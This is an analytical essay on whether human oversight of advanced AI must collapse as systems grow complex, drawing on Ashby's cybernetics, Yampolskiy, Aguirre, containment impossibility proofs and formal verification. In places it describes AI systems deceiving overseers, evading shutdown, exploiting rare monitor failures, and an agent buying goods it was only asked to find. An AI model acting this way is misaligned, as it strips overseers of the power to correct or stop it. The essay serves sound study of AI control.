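# Does human control of advanced AI collapse as systems grow more complex? The argument and the case for human oversight

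## The claim that partial human control collapses, and what it would take to be true

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to decide what AI systems do, and to correct or stop them when they do something else. For most of the history of computing, hardly anyone doubted that people had this control. Doubts have grown because developers now build systems that plan and act on their own, often faster than anyone can follow, and because some developers intend to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Much of AI law and safety research aims for something between halting the most advanced systems, as some people want, and handing them more and more decisions, as others would.

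That middle course is partial control, meaning any arrangement in which AI systems act with some autonomy while people keep real power to correct or stop them. Some writers call it moderate or balanced control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, divides the user's power into limiting what an agent will do, stopping it while it acts, and reversing its actions afterwards. In one minor case, a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through a web browser, to find cheap eggs, and Operator bought a dozen. The user would have received only a list if Operator's settings had limited it to reporting.

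The collapse claim is that partial control must become nominal as AI systems grow more complex, so that people keep the formal right to decide but can no longer judge or change what happens. The opposing view, the oversight case, is that good design, selective checking and help from AI can keep people's power real. The collapse claim is stronger than a warning that control might fail, because it rules out every form of partial control, including those nobody has tried.

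### The argument in five premises

Supporters of the collapse claim put it in different ways. Laid out in full, the argument needs something like this:

1. *Growth.* As AI advances, the volume, difficulty and coupling of what people must control all increase.
2. *Fixed capacity.* The unaided human capacity to read, judge and react does not increase with them.
3. *Matching.* Control requires a capacity that matches the system under control.
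4. *No rescue.* AI assistance cannot fill the gap, because the assistants then escape oversight in their turn.
5. *Competition.* Those who slow down to keep control lose to those who do not.

If AI systems keep growing more complex while human capacity stays fixed, the gap between them widens, and if control requires capacity that matches a system's complexity, people eventually lose control. The last two premises rule out two ways of preventing this, which are using machines to supply the missing capacity and keeping the machines simple enough to manage.

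The argument depends on all five premises, so a defender of oversight has to refute only one. Someone who gave each premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all five together a 59 per cent chance. The premises are probably not independent, though, because if nobody can keep up with AI output, AI assistants are also hard to check. Refuting a premise shows only that collapse is not inevitable, and control could still fail through carelessness or bad luck. Competition is also a threat without the other four premises, since rivals may remove working oversight to save money.

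"Complexity" here covers three kinds of problem: volume, such as ten thousand routine code changes a day; difficulty, such as a proof that no reviewer can follow; and coupling, such as two individually sound trading programs that trigger each other. Research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways for a weaker overseer to supervise a more capable system, has addressed both volume and difficulty without always distinguishing them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both standard definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 how to use a limited amount of human oversight in training, which is closer to a problem of volume. Bowman and colleagues asked in 2022 how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, which is a problem of difficulty. *Comprehension Audits* reports no known work on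 how human overseers themselves could keep up when automated AI research produces code and experiments in bulk.

Coupling between AI systems gets less attention. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists agents and subagents that interact at superhuman speed among the practical obstacles to oversight. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) identifies another obstacle: networks of AI systems connected through data interfaces and cloud services, which a centralised controller handles badly.

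### Where the oversight case attacks

Defenders of oversight can grant that unaided human capacity stays roughly where it is. They mainly dispute the matching premise, and *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) states the objection clearly. When an AI system writes software beyond its reviewer's ability, the reviewer cannot be expected to assess each change. The reviewer can still assess the decisions and contracts (the stated requirements) that every change has to satisfy, because these are short, rarely altered and far fewer. People verify the requirements, and machinery handles the step from requirements to code. The paper presents this as opinion, and the argument depends heavily on the machinery working and on a short contract capturing what the owners care about.

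*The Oversight Game* (2025) offers a firmer but narrower result. It models oversight as a game in which the human and the AI agent are both players, and proves that strategically minimising oversight is compatible with safety guarantees under certain structural conditions. Less checking therefore does not always mean less safety, but it is harder to establish whether a given deployment meets those conditions.

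Limits on what systems may do also weaken the growth premise, which is about what people *must* control. An agent that can only report leaves them less to control than an equally capable agent that can spend money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis, similarly argues that effective control does not require a person to approve every action if bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures preserve the ability to constrain the system when conditions change. However, somebody has to set these limits in advance. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that an undo button works only if designers made the operation preserve whatever is needed to reverse it.

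The collapse claim depends on the no-rescue premise, which says that AI assistance cannot work. The evidence on this is unsettled in both directions and shows only that such assistance is unproven. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the leading ideas, which are to give the weaker overseer more computing power or to have capable systems debate each other. It adds that these might not scale to superhuman systems, and it lists as a core research gap that no one has verified whether the AI overseers' aims match those of the people relying on them. *Human-controllable AI* calls the same worry the "control paradox", in which people add monitoring and explanation tools to gain control and the tools become new black boxes. Experiments that *The Oversight Game* reviews suggest that weak language models can judge strong ones in some settings, but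 that the method breaks down when the capability gap becomes too large. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

The competition premise gets the weakest reply. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* holds that the boundary of human authority should stay put as capability grows, and that exercising this authority should become less burdensome. If it became easy enough, careful developers would give up little by being careful. But the paper's position is again an opinion about what ought to happen, with no forecast that it will.

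### What Yampolskiy and Aguirre claim

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is among the best-known defenders of the view that people cannot control advanced AI. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) sorts control by how much the machine decides, using a self-driving car as an example. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and stops at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it drives to the gym without waiting for a command because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

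Partial control sits mostly in the middle of this scale, and Yampolskiy's claims about the middle are milder than the paper's reputation suggests. He thinks some kinds of control may be possible in certain situations, but that partial control is likely to be "insufficient in most cases". Implicit and aligned control trade safety against control and guarantee neither. But he also describes a possible equilibrium in which people sacrifice some capability for some control and give the system some autonomy. He writes that such a system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk", which a supporter of human oversight could accept.

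The collapse claim itself appears in Yampolskiy's discussion of a fifth, hybrid type, which joins a human and an AI system into one entity. He predicts that the AI part will improve while the brain stays the same, so the human part will become a bottleneck and eventually drop out of the joint control, openly or in practice. This prediction combines growth, fixed capacity and matching. He considers enhancing the brain, but answers that this would replace humanity with what is essentially a different species.

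Yampolskiy's paper can conclude that the control problem is unsolvable and still leave room for a tolerable equilibrium because it asks whether control can be guaranteed in the worst case. That case is a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he leaves average cases to future work. He requires both safety and control with 100 per cent certainty, because he recognises no partial safety where human existence is at stake. Someone who would accept some residual risk, or who is asking about less extreme systems, can accept his conclusion and still think partial control workable. He also treats increased autonomy as synonymous with decreased safety, which builds part of the conclusion into the terms. An earlier version, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), ends by stating that less intelligent agents cannot "permanently" control more intelligent ones, which is consistent with control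 that lasts for a decade or up to some level of capability.

Anthony Aguirre comes closer to the full argument in the 2025 study *Control Inversion*. Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. He argues that superintelligent agents would take power from the people who build them instead of granting it, and he gives three reasons. First, control is adversarial, and the opponent is faster and more strategic than people are. Second, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would become impossible or meaningless. Third, races between developers and commercial pressure to delegate weaken existing controls. Jack Clark, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, found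 the second reason "quite persuasive" in issue 435 of his newsletter *Import AI*, partly because of Aguirre's comparison with a chief executive who lives at a fiftieth of the company's speed.

The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), which introduced the study, limits the claim to the current development path. Aguirre allows that there might be a technical route to controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems (ones whose properties their developers have proved mathematically) whose capability grows only gradually, though taking it would mean reversing present priorities almost completely. On that reading, the claim depends heavily on the competition premise.

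### What counts as control

Aguirre defines meaningful human control by five conditions: people can comprehend the system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. Comprehension is the most demanding of these, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) leaves it out of its definition of control. ARCHES defines comprehension as understanding how a system works and what it will do, instruction as conveying what it should do, and control as the ability to retain or regain command of a situation, especially when comprehension or instruction has failed. A person who can shut down a system they don't understand has some control in this sense.

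*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the controller rather than the machine. It defines being in control as being able to choose goals that one can plausibly reach but that would not come about anyway, and then to reach them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens anyway. Control requires four things: the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; a wide enough range of responses to meet disturbances, an idea from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby; and subsystems whose goals fit the overall ones. In the paper's notation, a function *f*(*g*, *s*) takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for pursuing it, and returns yes or no. An entity is in control of *g* if it has some *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. It can therefore control a goal without controlling the sub-goals beneath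 it.

Their running example is a delivery company. The company does not decide how a driver handles the truck or takes out the packages, but it is in control of delivery because it reliably gets its parcels delivered on schedule. If it replaced its dispatch office with an AI system whose routing nobody in the company understood, parcels might still arrive on time, and the system might still take on new targets whenever the managers set them. In that case, the company would have lost meaningful control by Aguirre's conditions, because nobody there would understand the routing, but it would have lost no control at the level it cares about by the definition of Chin and colleagues.

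The opposite result is also possible. The managers could fully understand the dispatch system and be free to overrule it or switch it off, while outsiders' AI agents flood the company with fake orders until deliveries fail. All five of Aguirre's conditions would hold for the company's own system, but the company would still be out of control in the other sense. Chin and colleagues have real cases of this type in mind, such as courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. They argue that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, and without any AI system gaining control.

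Their definition might count luck as control. If the dispatch system's aims merely happen to match the company's, everything looks fine until the managers want something else. The definition guards against this by requiring that people can reset their goals, which for a powerful AI system comes close to Aguirre's condition of goal modification. The real disagreement is over whether people must understand what they control. Partial control, in the sense of real power to correct or stop a system, requires more than good results but doesn't require full comprehension.

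Chin and colleagues summarise a further dispute over how much control people ought to want. Nyholm argued in 2022 that control has several dimensions (it can be direct or indirect, robust or fragile) and is not always good. Control over other people, as in slavery, is not good in the way self-control usually is, so some forms of control over AI might be bad too. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. This is about as direct an endorsement of partial control as the literature offers, but Aguirre could accept that such control is desirable and still argue that nobody will achieve it.

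### How control is lost

Loss of control is active when an AI system works against the people in charge, for example by deceiving them or evading shutdown. It is passive when the system doesn't resist but people stop using power they still formally hold. Yampolskiy illustrates the passive kind with a long quotation from the anti-technology manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with his bombs. Kaczynski describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for anyone to make and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives a recent academic version of the argument, in which a more capable tier of government gradually displaces a weaker one as it proves better at solving more and more problems. The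 paper cites the precedent of emergency power, which from the Roman dictator onwards has tended to expand and become normal once any of the conditions that stabilised it weakened. The analogy is suggestive, but Roman dictators had human ambitions, which an AI system may not share.

Passive loss matters more to the collapse claim because it can happen without a hostile machine. It also makes the human overseer's position important. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in.

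The main threat to human approval is the volume of decisions. An approver who lacks the time or the information to evaluate a decision may sign it anyway, which makes their control nominal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the same problem in an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services without it.

Speed is the main threat to monitoring. *Regulating AI Agents* describes meaningful oversight as real-time monitoring with the power to override, and cautions that kill switches and rollbacks may not always work on agents that take irreversible actions. In the cases collected in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, users who regained control generally did so through something outside the interaction, such as police entering an apartment, a second device, or an administrator.

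*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) combines the two positions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk system, and the paper concludes from this that a consent screen at the start of a task is not enough. Someone must be able to withdraw an agent's permissions halfway through, and some component must be able to block the agent's calls to outside tools. The paper recommends keeping approval requests for consequential actions and showing what the agent is about to do, with what data and on whose authority. People approve mechanically if they get too many requests, but if they get too few, the request arrives after an irreversible step. The paper treats the right number as an unsolved research question.

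## Whether a fixed human capacity can govern a growing system

How many approval requests a person can handle is one case of the broader question of how much a controller of limited capacity can govern. The fixed-capacity premise is hard to dispute for a single unaided person, since people read and react about as fast as they always have. The matching premise, that a controller's capacity must match the system it controls, is less obvious. The best argument for it comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

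### Ashby's law

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treats regulation as a game played on a table. One player, D, picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The regulator, R, sees the row and picks a column, which stands for a response. The cell where they meet is the outcome. R wants as few different outcomes as possible, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. Here is a small example, with R's best choices in bold:

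| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | e |
| 2 | d | **a** |
| 3 | **b** | f |
| 4 | e | **b** |
| 5 | **c** | d |
| 6 | f | **c** |

Since each outcome appears at most once per column, two columns let it cover at most two rows, and six rows need at least three outcomes. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction:

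*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

Each *V* is a variety, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, measured in bits. This is the law of requisite variety.

The collapse claim concerns a system that grows while its overseer's capacity stays fixed. Suppose an AI coding agent can break an online service in 1,000 distinct ways, and its overseer has 10 possible responses, such as undoing the last change or revoking a password. At least 1,000/10 = 100 outcomes remain, or about 6.6 bits. If the agent later finds 2,000 ways to break the service and the overseer still has 10 responses, the minimum rises to 200.

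No experiment could refute the law, as Ashby points out, because it is a fact about how symbols can fill a rectangular table. Whether it applies to a given case depends on the condition that no outcome repeats within a column, and that condition often fails. Suppose the 1,000 faults fall into 10 classes of 100, and one response repairs every fault in a class. Undoing the last change, for example, might repair all hundred faults that come from bad code. Each outcome now appears 100 times in its column. For columns in which every outcome appears *k* times, the law becomes:

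*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − log *k* − *V*(responses)

The minimum is now 9.97 − 6.64 − 3.32, which is zero apart from rounding. Zero bits means a single outcome, and the overseer can keep the service running through any of the thousand faults with ten responses, one for each class.

An off switch can handle any number of faults with one response, if shutting the system down is acceptable for all of them. The law therefore sets no limit on the size of a system that people can stop, provided that the switch works and they can bear the losses from a shutdown.

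Ashby argues that large systems are usually hard to regulate because of the variety of the disturbances, which tends to rise with size. He warns against blaming size itself, which is only easier to notice. The growth premise therefore has to mean that the number of situations needing *different* responses is rising, and a count of AI agents or code changes doesn't establish that.

A regulator also has to find out in time which response to use. Ashby shows that its capacity as a communication channel limits how much it can regulate. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each manoeuvring with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can together pass on 576,000 bits a day, and he can dictate 360,000. Even with complete information about the enemy, his orders could answer less than 4 per cent of the enemy's variety. A regulator with a fixed channel capacity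 faces this limit however it reorganises itself internally. Ashby applies the same reasoning to dictators, concluding that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more".

This is about as much support as mathematics can give premises 2 and 3. Yet generals command armies of that size, and one dictator did enormous damage, so the model of a single person responding to every disturbance leaves something out.

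### Does a controller need a model?

The law of requisite variety concerns how many responses a regulator has. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) concerns how those responses relate to the system. Its title suggests an easy argument that human control will collapse: if controlling a system requires a model of it, and nobody can hold a model of a superintelligence in their head, then nobody can control one.

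The theorem is only that the *simplest* optimal regulator has one response to each event in the system, given by a mapping *h*: *S* → *R* from events to responses. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are.

To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gave one response to an event and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Shifting a little probability toward one of the two responses would make the outcomes more predictable, which is impossible because the regulator is already optimal. Any responses it mixes must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without loss. The regulator then assigns one response to each event.

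"Model" here means only that rule. The rule can give the same response to a hundred different faults, and for the off switch it gives the same response to everything. It doesn't have to describe how the system works. Ashby had earlier given the example of a child who learns to ride a bicycle knowing only that pressing the pedals turns the wheels.

Conant and Ashby also note that some regulators that are not models perform equally well, though they are needlessly complex. Their theorem describes the best possible regulator, so it does not require a merely adequate regulator to be a model.

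The proof assumes that the system's statistics are constant, which causes trouble for overseers of AI. If the statistics change slowly, the best regulator still has a mapping, but the mapping has to change with them. An overseer's rules for one AI model may be out of date when the next model behaves differently. Under the theorem, a good regulator needs a model of the system, but that doesn't mean anyone can build one. Crutchfield observes in *Requisite Complexity*, a modern commentary on the theorem, that prediction and design are inherently difficult in complex systems, with chaos as an obvious example.

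### Speed

A person on the loop usually steps in after something has started to go wrong. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it inferior to acting on the cause of a disturbance. For example, a centre in a cow's brain generates heat only after the blood has cooled, while nerves in the skin detect cold air and trigger heating before the blood cools. Error-controlled regulation can never remove all errors, and the damage done before it responds depends on how fast the system runs.

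Aguirre's *Control Inversion* describes a chief executive who lives at a fiftieth of the company's speed. During the executive's eight-hour night, 400 hours pass for the company, or nearly seventeen days. A question that takes the executive ten minutes to answer holds up the company for more than eight hours. In Clark's retelling, the well-meaning staff find bureaucratic ways around an executive who is so rarely available, and gradually transfer the power to act to themselves.

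The analogy works without a hostile company, so it illustrates passive loss of control well. But it assumes that the executive has no trusted deputies who work at the company's speed, and advocates of oversight propose exactly such deputies. The staff could also wait eight hours for a signature on the few decisions that matter most. If they stop asking even for those, it is because the delay would hurt the company too much, and the argument then rests more on competition than on matching.

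Aguirre has a more extreme version, in which a loyal AI system serves a potted fern. The fern may have left detailed notes, and the system can ask it one question a week. Fifty-two yes-or-no answers a year provide up to 52 bits, enough to pick out one option from about 4.5 quadrillion. In a similar example from Ashby, someone who could learn, once a second, which half of the remaining universe contained a particular atom would find it in just over four minutes. So a slow channel can be enough to choose among a very large number of options, provided that the questions divide them up well. But the AI system writes the fern's questions, which gives it a great deal of power.

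AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) makes the general case, using "x-risk" to mean a risk to humanity's existence. It argues that advancing AI may produce very rapid change, and that faster change reduces human control because people need time to notice problems and choose responses. On this argument, the pace could become so fast that people have almost no relevant involvement, and a future that people don't keep choosing is likely to be bad for them. The page compares the problem to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car covers before the driver reacts, a part that even perfect brakes can't shorten.

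"Speed" has several meanings here. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, which is the chief executive's problem. Developers may also release new AI systems faster than earlier technologies of similar importance were released, or AI may speed up social change and the invention of other technologies, such as weapons. These last two kinds of speed affect institutions more than individual operators. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's point that if powerful agents follow soon after the first serious warning signs, researchers and governments have less time to act on what they learned.

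AI Impacts also lists objections. It is unclear whether AI will accelerate progress more than other technologies do, or whether deliberate steering has ever played a large part in civilisation's survival. AI will also probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. I would be wary of relying on past survival, since earlier technologies left people time to cope without much planning. The objection about detection and response is stronger, and it shifts the question from whether people can react in time to whether the automated systems that react for them work.

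### The control paradox

Adding brakes, monitors and explanation tools also makes a system more complex, which is the source of the control paradox in *Human-controllable AI*. Ashby gives a reason to expect this. Every part whose initial state is uncertain, or that the outside world can affect, adds to the variety a regulator has to deal with.

The coding agent example gives rough numbers for this trade-off. Suppose a monitoring tool sorts the agent's 1,000 faults into the 10 classes. The overseer then has to tell apart 10 situations instead of 1,000, which takes 3.32 bits instead of 9.97. But the tool can also fail. If it has one working state and three faulty ones, the overseer may need to distinguish up to 40 situations, which takes 5.32 bits, still far less than without the tool.

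A tool therefore helps an overseer when it removes more variety than it adds. Many tools surely do, including the automation in modern airliners. AI tools may do worse for two reasons. An overseer often cannot see which state an AI monitor is in, and so cannot tell a faulty one from a working one. And a hostile AI system could look for the rare conditions under which the monitor fails, so that a small addition in bits leads to a large loss. The paradox describes a real drawback, but it doesn't show that the drawback always outweighs the benefit.

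### Regulating only what matters

Ashby defines successful regulation as keeping a few essential variables within an acceptable range while others may vary. An animal, for example, has to keep its temperature within certain limits but can change its position. In the first version of the coding example, 100 outcomes remained. If the service works in all 100 and only the layout of the log files differs, the overseer has lost nothing. Ashby adds that lowering standards can also make regulation possible, which he calls a "somewhat trivial solution". It is hard for people overseeing AI to tell whether they are sensibly narrowing what they regulate or quietly lowering their standards.

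Chin and colleagues, who use the example of a delivery company that controls its deliveries without controlling how its drivers drive, extend requisite variety beyond the number of responses an overseer has. They also include how often the overseer can intervene, how quickly it reacts and how far it reaches. This makes the requirement more realistic but also stricter, because an overseer with the right ten responses still falls short if it can use them only once a day.

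Some disturbances need no response because something passive absorbs them. A shop with a week's stock can ignore a late delivery. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online Principia Cybernetica, adds this buffering to the law as a term *K*, which lowers the minimum just as log *k* does above. Limits on what AI systems may do would also reduce the variety that reaches people.

### Filtering and hierarchy

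Organisations have long managed more variety than any of their members could handle. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied Ashby's law to companies, described two ways they do it. They filter, or attenuate, the variety that reaches managers, and they amplify the variety of managers' responses. Monthly figures and exception reports act as filters, while staff act as an amplifier when they turn a short instruction into hundreds of detailed decisions. A real general can manage with 360,000 bits a day in the same way, because division commanders deal with most of the enemy's manoeuvres.

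Beer's approach makes sense of ordinary management, but measuring the variety of a company is much harder than counting the rows of a table. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, argues that applications of the law to institutions or whole nations are "more art than science". The same caution applies to citing the law as proof that humanity will lose control.

Filters also discard information. Ashby describes a machine with five states that always ends up in one of two loops. In a simplified description with only two states, the same machine appears to move once and then stop. The description is correct at its own level of detail, but someone who relied on it could not tell which loop the machine had entered, or even that it was still moving. A manager who sees only a summary of AI agents' activity may have the same problem.

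Hierarchy works best when the parts of a system have little effect on each other. If an overseer can deal with each part separately, ten parts with ten states each give 100 cases to learn. If the right response depends on the states of all ten together, there are 10 billion. Ashby thought regulation would be impossible in a world where everything affected everything else, so that turning a page might change the lights and start the table moving. He thought that on earth it was very common for things to be largely independent. It is uncertain whether this will stay common among AI agents that trade, negotiate and write code together, so coupling is a greater threat to filtering than volume is.

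### Building a regulator

People can also build something that regulates for them. Ashby compares this with a crane, whose driver supplies hardly any of the power that lifts the load. In one of his examples, a water bath needs its temperature corrected up or down 100 times a day for a year, which takes 36,500 one-bit decisions. If someone can design a thermostat with 1,000 bits' worth of choices, the thermostat makes all those corrections and multiplies the designer's regulating power about 36 times.

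In another example, twenty men have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They might fail if they worked the controls in every room themselves, but succeed as mechanics who maintain air-conditioners. This doesn't break the law of requisite variety, because the extra information comes from each room's air, which acts on the air-conditioner directly rather than through a mechanic. An AI assistant that checks other AI systems would be an amplifier of the same general kind.

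Amplification has limits that matter for AI. A thermostat is worth building because the same disturbances keep coming back. When an event happens only once, as in Ashby's example of an observatory planning for a supernova, the director has to work out each possibility in advance. The worst AI failures might be like that, with no earlier cases on which to test the machinery. Amplification also depends on whoever made the regulator. Someone with an unsteady electricity supply can fix it by choosing a stabiliser from a catalogue of three items, but only if the manufacturer is skilled and the catalogue describes the item truthfully.

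Ashby also separates regulating a system from deciding what it should do. He adds a controller who sets the target and a regulator who obeys. If the regulator perfectly cancels every disturbance, the controller has complete control over the outcome, however little they know about the disturbances. This explains how a dictator with only one person's capacity to regulate could do so much, since other people carried out the orders. It is also the most hopeful reading of Ashby's law for people who oversee AI, because they could keep setting the targets while machines did the regulating. But it requires a regulator that obeys, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether an AI regulator would.

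### Where the capacity has to be

The matching premise has two possible readings. The first is that the combined capacity of people, machines, buffers and limits must match the disturbances that matter, which Ashby's law proves within its conditions. The second is that unaided human minds must hold all that capacity. Ashby's law does not imply this, and thermostats are a counterexample. The collapse claim needs either the second reading or the no-rescue premise, to show that the machines supplying the missing capacity would also escape control.

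People would still have to choose the AI overseers. Ashby observes that making a regulator is itself an act of regulation, because the maker has to select a good design from many bad ones. If one in 1,000 possible AI overseers were trustworthy, selecting it would take only about 10 bits of information. But bits measure how many alternatives a choice rules out, not how hard it is to choose correctly. A person with plenty of time and bandwidth might still have no reliable way to tell whether a particular AI overseer is honest, even though that is a one-bit question.

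## What the impossibility proofs show

Whether a program will ever harm anyone is a yes-or-no question, like whether an AI overseer is honest. Some writers argue that no machine can reliably answer the question about harm, even in theory, because of a result the mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936. If they are right, mathematics supports the no-rescue premise, since people could not rely on any AI system to check another.

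### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it is often, but not always, easy to tell which. For example, a program could check the odd numbers in order and stop at the first one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. It finishes only if such an odd number exists, so predicting whether it will finish means settling a question in number theory.

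The halting problem is to find one procedure that predicts correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt or run forever. Turing showed that there is no such procedure. If there were, someone could use it to write a program that takes the text of any program and predicts whether that program halts when run on its own text. The new program would then loop forever if the prediction is "halts" and stop if it is "runs forever". When run on its own text, it would do the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure would be wrong in at least this case.

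In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues give the example of whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. They add that superintelligence is also such a property, so people might not know when it had arrived. Rice's theorem covers a program's behaviour but not its text, so anyone can still check whether a program contains a particular command.

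### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues start from a best case, in which someone has already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. Containing an AI system then depends on a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which returns TRUE if program *R* harms people when it runs on input *D*, and FALSE if it does not. They prove that nobody can write this function:

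1. Take any program *T* and input *I*. *T* runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* and then carries out an action that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if *T* finishes. It therefore harms people if *T* halts, and otherwise does not.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. TRUE means that *T* halts, and FALSE means that it runs forever.
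5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program and that its input is the state of the world. Anyone who wanted to contain it would then have to deal with HaltHarm and similar programs.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge disputed this step in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), arguing that developers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Developers could also build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

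The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, either. HaltHarm can be two lines long, and the theorem applied to software in 1953 just as it applies to AI now. A limit that has always applied to software can't explain why control would fail only once systems grow more complex. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, and that no smartphone app has yet started a nuclear war. They doubt that superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense, and they may be right, but the theorem doesn't settle that question.

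Alfonseca and colleagues come closest to linking their result to complexity when they discuss busy beavers. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among simple machines with a given number of internal states. People can identify it for some sizes, but the algorithm they need grows without limit as the machines get bigger, much as the matching premise requires. The five-state record holder halts after 47,176,870 steps, and one six-state machine runs for more than 10^36,534. But a busy beaver is the most extreme machine of its size, and few engineers want to build anything like it. Even extreme cases can be resolved with effort. About 40 five-state machines were still unresolved when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, and an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled them all in 2024.

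### What a cautious checker costs

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in practice, people will at best have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". But a checker can be designed so that its only errors are rejections of safe programs.

Suppose an AI agent writes 1,000 scripts for a company's database, and the company wants to be sure that none deletes a customer record. A simple checker approves a script only if it contains no delete command and cannot run or write other code. If scripts have no other way to delete records, the checker never approves a dangerous one. If 950 of the scripts are safe and 600 of those pass, the checker has rejected 350 safe scripts, or 37 per cent of the safe ones. Some of these delete only temporary files, and one contains a delete command that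 never runs because its condition is never true. A better checker that recognises temporary files might reject only 150 safe scripts, or 16 per cent. By Rice's theorem, no improvement can eliminate false rejections for all possible programs, but the theorem sets no minimum for the scripts this company needs.

Rejecting scripts makes the agent less useful. The company can do without the rejected scripts, have the agent rewrite them in a form the checker can clear, or pay people to review them, which brings back the problem of volume. Sometimes the loss is too great. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Seshia and colleagues that a cautious model of a system's surroundings may produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless.

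Caution also helps when whoever wrote a program may be hostile. A checker that is wrong about one in a million ordinary programs could still let through an AI system that searches for the exception, whereas a checker whose approvals are always right leaves no such exception to find. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* calls this kind of protection "subversion resistance".

A time limit also avoids the theorem. If the company stops every script after a million steps, the checker can run each one for a million steps on a copy of the database and see whether it does harm. HaltHarm either reaches its harmful action in that time or never does. This works well when the input is known in advance. However, an agent that responds to messages could receive too many different inputs to test, since even a 100-bit message has about 10^30 possible forms. Checking such an agent requires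 an argument that covers every input at once.

### Systems built with a proof

Formal verification supplies such an argument by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so a simple checker can vet the work of a far more capable author. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose building advanced AI on this principle, with AI helping to write the proofs and to work out which algorithms neural networks have learned. They call this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled general AI.

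In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that people will be able to extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as networks become more intelligent. If so, smarter systems might be easier to control, contrary to the collapse claim. His team is trying the approach on the messaging app Signal. This is a useful test, but correct behaviour for Signal is much easier to specify than good behaviour in the world.

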